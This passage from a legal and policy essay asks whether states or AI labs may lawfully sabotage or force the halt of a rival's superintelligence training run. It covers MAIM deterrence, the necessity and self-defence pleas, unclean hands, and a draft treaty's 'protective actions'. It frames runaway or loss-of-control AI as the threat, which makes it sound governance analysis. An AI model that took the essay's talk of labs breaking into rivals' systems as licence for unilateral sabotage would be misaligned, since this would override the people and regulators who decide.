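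They add that sabotage may be unlawful intervention if it is meant to dictate what another state does or to deprive it of control over matters it is entitled to decide. This is awkward for MAIM because deterrence relies on the kind of sabotage that looks most like coercion. A secret operation that spoils some data might escape the rule, but a deterrent has to be known, and its purpose is to make another government abandon a policy it has chosen.

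Self-defence would be a better plea for the government, because the article on self-defence has no contribution bar. Corn and Jensen think the plea is unavailable, since China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack. Supporters of deterrence disagree. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". It argues that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, so the researchers mistook self-defence for aggression.

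That argument works when the state making it is holding back. But if pursuing dominance is an act of war, a government that has also pursued it has committed one too. The foreign state would have had an equal right to sabotage that government first, so the plea no longer separates the defender from the aggressor.

#### Funding the race, and failing to stop it

Necessity is the only defence left to the government. The Government of Japan accepts that states can plead necessity in cases involving cyber operations if they meet the conditions in Article 25. According to *Plea of necessity*, a reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, states cannot plead necessity if they have "substantially contributed" to their own situation.

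Funding a national race to superintelligence looks like a substantial contribution to any emergency that results. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that such a race is self-defeating because it makes war and loss of control more likely. It also argues that the case for racing assumes, among other things, that governments are well informed about the military advantage superintelligence could bring. A government that raced for that reason can't easily claim later that it didn't know how dangerous the technology was to others. Like Hungary, it sped up the project despite knowing the danger. Its necessity plea therefore fails if any causal link is enough to bar it, and probably also fails if the rule requires fault.

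It's harder to say what happens if the government funded nothing and simply left its companies alone. CCDCOE's *Scenario 11* deals with a similar case, in which a company sells surveillance tools in breach of an embargo. The state does not become responsible for the company's conduct by failing to prosecute it, but failing to bring its law into line with a treaty is the state's own omission. Schmid and Erceiş (2023), in *The Attribution of Omissions*, argue that attributing omissions to states is far more straightforward than governments seem to realise.

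Lawyers normally look for a duty that the state failed to perform. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that human rights law imposes one, because the right to life requires states to take precautions against AI catastrophes. If that is right, a government that let its labs race has broken the law, which makes the case against it easy. Even if the argument fails, the government may still have contributed to the danger, since a lawful omission can count as a contribution under Article 25.

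The omission also needs to have made a difference. Suppose that neither Iceland nor a country with four frontier labs has an AI law. Iceland's omission changed nothing, because it had no lab to restrain. The other government knew about the danger and could have slowed the race with a statute. It seems fair to count its failure to do so as a contribution, at least from when the companies warned it in writing. If the government says it left the labs alone for fear of a foreign rival, it needs the same evidence as the companies do when they use that argument to justify racing.

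#### Whether deterrence can survive the bar

A defender of MAIM could object that this result would ruin it. Only states with AI industries are likely to have the experts and hackers to recognise a superintelligence project and disable it. If their past bars them from pleading necessity, no state can lawfully carry out the threat, so it deters less and the race goes on.

Deterrence doesn't depend that much on the law. A government that expects sabotage will be deterred whether or not a tribunal would later call the sabotage wrongful, and a state that expects superintelligence to destroy it will not be deterred by having to pay damages. The bar on invoking necessity would do the most harm afterwards, if a tribunal ordered the state to let the foreign run continue. Requiring the state to pay compensation instead would avoid that.

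A state can also improve its position before it acts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that mutual deterrence slows a country's own development as well as its rival's, whereas a race speeds up both. A government that really accepts MAIM is therefore reducing its contribution to the danger, because its own superintelligence project is as exposed to sabotage as anyone else's. It could go further and stop its own labs first. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a strategy in which the United States halts domestic development and uses its lead to negotiate an international halt. According to the paper, this would be a clear and costly signal that the United States takes the risk seriously. A government that had done this and been ignored would still have to answer for its earlier part in creating the danger, but it could argue much more convincingly that sabotage was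 the only option left.

Bombing is different because necessity does not cover the use of force, even by a state that did nothing to cause the emergency. When Iran bombed data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, it "undeniably initiated" armed conflicts with both countries, according to an analysis by Just Security, an online legal journal. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI projects may become so well protected that sabotage stops working, leaving the threat of missiles as the only deterrent. The government's part in causing the emergency would then hardly matter, because necessity would never cover the only action that could work.

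### Somebody else acts on the evidence

Lab A could instead take what it knows to a court, a regulator or a treaty body. If that body has the legal power to stop the run, doing so breaks no rule, and neither the body nor Lab A needs a necessity defence. Lab A's own racing then affects only whether people should believe its evidence.

The AI researchers who criticised pivotal acts in 2022 had something like this in mind. They agreed that humanity should be able to shut down a runaway AI project, preferably by disabling the hardware, but objected to AI companies planning to do it themselves. They thought the usual argument for a pivotal act has a gap, because even if the first company to build safe advanced AI cannot leave every other project running, it doesn't follow that the company has to stop them itself. Well before that point, it will have built systems with surprising abilities, which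 it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed such things were possible. Those outsiders can then act with an authority that the company lacks.

#### Courts and unclean hands

Even here, A's past conduct can count against it. In countries with English legal traditions, a judge may refuse an injunction (a court order to stop doing something) to a claimant with "unclean hands", meaning one who has behaved badly in the same matter. If A sues B directly, B's lawyers will point to A's years of racing. The doctrine is narrower than Article 25, because the misconduct has to be closely connected with the claim, and judges can disregard the misconduct when the public interest is strong enough. A can avoid the problem by giving its evidence to a public official who can sue in his own name, as California's attorney general did over the Hugging Face attack.

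A regulator that has just read A's account of why B's training run is dangerous may well scrutinize A's own training too, which A would not do itself. A company that is willing to hand over its evidence knowing this has given good proof of its sincerity.

#### What the draft treaty would allow

If B is in another country, a domestic court may have no power over it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a complete draft treaty for such cases, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to stop superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 computing operations, a limit that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, exceeded about fourfold. Member states would also have to monitor large clusters of AI chips.

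A's researchers could report B's run through a whistleblower channel that protects anyone who provides credible information in good faith about a violation or another serious risk of extinction. They would not have to prove that the run would kill everyone. The draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as aimed at superintelligence, so the main question is how large the run is. This addresses the worry that companies will exaggerate, since the size of a run is much easier to check than a prediction about what it will produce.

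Under Article XII, a member state with credible evidence may then take "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes. Several conditions resemble those for necessity:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council.
- The state must publish a statement of what it is targeting and what would make it stop.
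- It must end the action once the danger is over, and may not use it to seize territory or change a government.
- The treaty's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and can call for sanctions if it was unjustified.

Article XII has no test for whether the acting state helped create the danger. Its drafters base it on self-defence, which does not exclude states that contributed to the danger, and a state that joined would have consented in advance to protective actions against it. A protective action against a country that had not joined would need the same justification as any other sabotage or attack, because that country would not have consented.

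The body that decides would not be innocent either. The Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, which Scher and colleagues call the centres of most frontier AI development. Both have a veto, and because the Council works by consensus, either could probably block a finding against itself. But the treaty's limits on training bind them too, so a member that acts against a rival's run would already have stopped its own prohibited training. That seems a better qualification than a clean past, which hardly any country able to enforce the treaty could claim.

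#### A week's delay

The drawback is that this process takes time. Under the draft, a state that raises a concern may have to wait five days for the accused state's explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Council can order an inspection, and the accused state has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. These two steps can take up to six days, plus the time the Council needs to agree. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling, but the draft lets states skip the earlier steps in an emergency.

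A hypothetical example shows how much a delay can matter. Suppose that 20 of every 100 alarms a lab raises about its rivals are real. A lab that always acts alone stops all 20 deadly training runs but also wrecks 80 harmless projects. A careful body wrecks only eight harmless projects but acts too late in two of the 20 real cases. Few people would accept two extinctions to spare 72 projects.

The answer is to stop the run first and inquire afterwards. In the United States, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it normally lasts at most 14 days. A body that could freeze all 100 runs within a day and then sort the real alarms from the false ones would prevent the 20 disasters, as long as none happened on that day, and would delay the 80 harmless projects by about two weeks. Lab A can't offer B a similar temporary pause, because B has no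 reason to trust a competitor to switch its systems back on and would have good reason to fight back.

#### If nobody listens

Critics of the 2022 argument replied that scientists had already shown they could make viruses more dangerous, and governments had not banned the research. They saw no reason to expect AI demonstrations to achieve more, since AI has far more money behind it. On this view, handing over the evidence lets Lab A avoid doing wrong itself but doesn't stop B's run.

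Lab A is asking for much less than a worldwide ban on a whole field, and an official who would never support such a ban might still freeze one run for two weeks. But the critics may be right about any particular government, and A then faces its original choice between breaking into B's systems and letting the run go ahead. Its legal position is better than before, because it can show that it tried the lawful route and found it closed.

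A's defence will depend partly on why the regulator did not stop B's run. If the regulator never replied, or lacked the power to act, A's argument that it had no alternative is about as strong as it could be. If the regulator examined the evidence and decided that the run was safe enough, A would be overruling that decision. In the Oakland cannabis case, the Supreme Court would not let the cooperative use necessity to reopen a question that Congress had already settled, and a judge might treat the regulator's decision in the same way. A might still be right about B's run, but it would be asking a court to trust a company that had raced for years over a regulator with no stake in the race, and it would need much stronger evidence than it had shown the regulator.
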